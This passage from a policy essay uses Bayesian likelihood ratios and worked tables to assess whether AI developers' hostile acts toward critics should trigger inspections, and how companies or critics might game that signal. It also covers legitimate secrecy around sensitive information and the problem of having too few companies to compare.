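Suppose that 5% of AI developers facing serious criticism have a hidden safety problem (an invented figure, because nobody knows the real one) and that a hostile act has a likelihood ratio of 3. That is about the ratio for lawsuits against short sellers as a predictor of delisting, before controlling for other factors. A hostile act would then raise the odds of a problem from 1:19 to 3:19, and the probability from 5% to about 14%.

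Whether a 14% chance of a problem justifies an inspection depends on how much the inspection costs and how much harm it could prevent. If an inspection costs 1 unit and saves S units on average when there is a problem, it is worthwhile when the probability of a problem multiplied by S is more than 1.

| What the overseer knows | Probability of a hidden problem | Inspection is worthwhile if S is more than |
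|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the company's conduct | 5% | 20 |
| A hostile act, likelihood ratio 3 | 14% | 7.3 |
| A hostile act, likelihood ratio 1.3 | 6.4% | 15.6 |

The signal changes the decision only if S is between 7.3 and 20. Below 7.3, an inspection isn't worth its cost even after a hostile act, and above 20, the overseer should inspect every developer. Only a handful of companies build advanced AI systems, and a serious failure of such a system could cost far more than 20 times as much as an inspection, so regular inspections of all these companies look sensible. A hostile act would then help the overseer decide which company to inspect first and where to spend extra time.

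The same 14% is far too low to justify a penalty for hiding a danger. If a regulator fined every hostile developer, 19 of every 22 companies fined would have no hidden problem. Many civil courts require that a claim be more likely true than not. With a starting probability of 5%, an act would need a likelihood ratio above 19 to meet that standard on its own. A regulator can still punish retaliation where the law forbids it, but it then has to prove the retaliation, and it doesn't have to show that the company was hiding anything.

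A clean inspection should also clear the company. Suppose that inspections find 80% of hidden problems and never raise a false alarm. If an inspector finds nothing at a hostile developer, the odds of a hidden problem fall from 3:19 to 0.6:19, or about 3%, which is lower than the 5% the overseer started with. An overseer who still suspected the company because of the original quarrel would be ignoring better evidence.

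### If companies learn to be polite

Once companies know that hostile acts trigger inspections, those with something to hide will avoid such acts. Suppose that 60% of developers with a hidden problem and 20% of the others commit a hostile act, which gives the likelihood ratio of 3. If half of the hostile developers with a problem stop committing such acts, the 60% falls to 30% and the ratio falls to 1.5. A hostile act then raises the probability of a hidden problem from 5% to only about 7%. The absence of hostile acts also becomes less reassuring, because the probability of a problem at a company with none rises from 2.6% to 4.4%.

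This is partly good, because a company that stops suing and dismissing its critics leaves more of them free to report what they know. The signal gets weaker partly because outsiders have better sources of information. Most overseers should be happy to lose the signal if genuine politeness replaces retaliation.

The greater danger is that companies will replace visible hostility with tactics that are harder to spot. They might refuse access from the start so that they never have to withdraw it, include a troublesome researcher in a general round of layoffs, or choose an auditor that asks few questions. These tactics take more effort than a friendly press release, but they would probably fool some overseers. The record therefore has to include access requests that a company never granted. An overseer could also check whether people who had raised concerns were more likely than their colleagues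 to be laid off.

### If critics learn to provoke

A rival or a campaigner could make false accusations, hoping to provoke the company into a hostile act that triggers an inspection. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might raise a safety concern first, so that the dismissal looks like retaliation. If such tactics raised the share of sound companies that commit a hostile act from 20% to 40%, the likelihood ratio would again fall to 1.5.

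A reasoned denial doesn't count as hostile, so companies can safely respond to critics by publishing evidence, correcting false statements or inviting someone independent to check. Farmland Partners had good reason to sue over a damaging false report, and an overseer should be able to note this next to the lawsuit. If managers documented an employee's poor work months before the employee raised any concern, retaliation is a less likely explanation.

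An overseer should examine the accusation as well as the developer's reaction, and test the accusation if that is easy. A hostile reply should carry less weight if the accusation is vague and comes from someone who profits from the dispute. False accusations would still waste some of the inspectors' time, which is another reason to limit the immediate consequence to an inspection. An inspection costs a company without hidden safety problems far less than a fine.

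### If a company has good reason for secrecy

AI developers hold information that could do harm if it leaked, including the models themselves, private conversations with users and instructions for attacks. In early December 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported that the White House had said AI companies' recent discoveries about the security of cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A company that finds such a weakness has good reason to tell the government first and keep its methods from the public. It would be a mistake to record that as hostility towards researchers who wanted the details.

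A developer can keep information from the public and still let someone check it. It can let a trusted evaluator read sensitive files on its premises, remove the dangerous details before sharing them, or propose another evaluator with a security clearance. The overseer should record whether the developer offered any of these options. If it offered none, the evaluator should state publicly that it could not check the withheld information, as a financial auditor would. The statement would not accuse the developer of anything, but readers would know how much of the safety claim rested on the developer's word.

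The same distinction applies to gag clauses. A company has a good reason to forbid employees from publishing a model's design, but a much weaker reason to forbid them from describing a danger to a regulator that can keep the information secret.

### If there are too few companies to compare

Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so chance can easily make one look worse than the rest. Suppose six developers are equally inclined to be hostile and each commits one hostile act a year on average. If the acts occur independently, there is about a 39% chance that at least one developer will commit three or more in a given year. A newspaper table of these counts could then make an ordinary company look like an obvious offender.

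Adding up the acts of a single company is also risky, because they are rarely independent. One aggressive lawyer might send five letters in a week, or one dispute might lead to three dismissals. Treating two acts as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the probability from 5% to 32%. If both came from the same dispute, that would make the case look much stronger than it is. An overseer should treat acts that come from the same dispute as one piece of evidence.

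Overseers would need many years of records to learn how well the signal works. If 5% of company-years involve a hidden problem, six companies would produce about three such cases in a decade, too few to estimate a likelihood ratio. Overseers could learn faster by checking whether hostile acts toward critics come before more common events, such as serious faults that an auditor finds. They could also combine the AI record with similar records from aviation, medicine and nuclear power, but would first need to check that a lawsuit or a dismissal means roughly the same thing in each industry.
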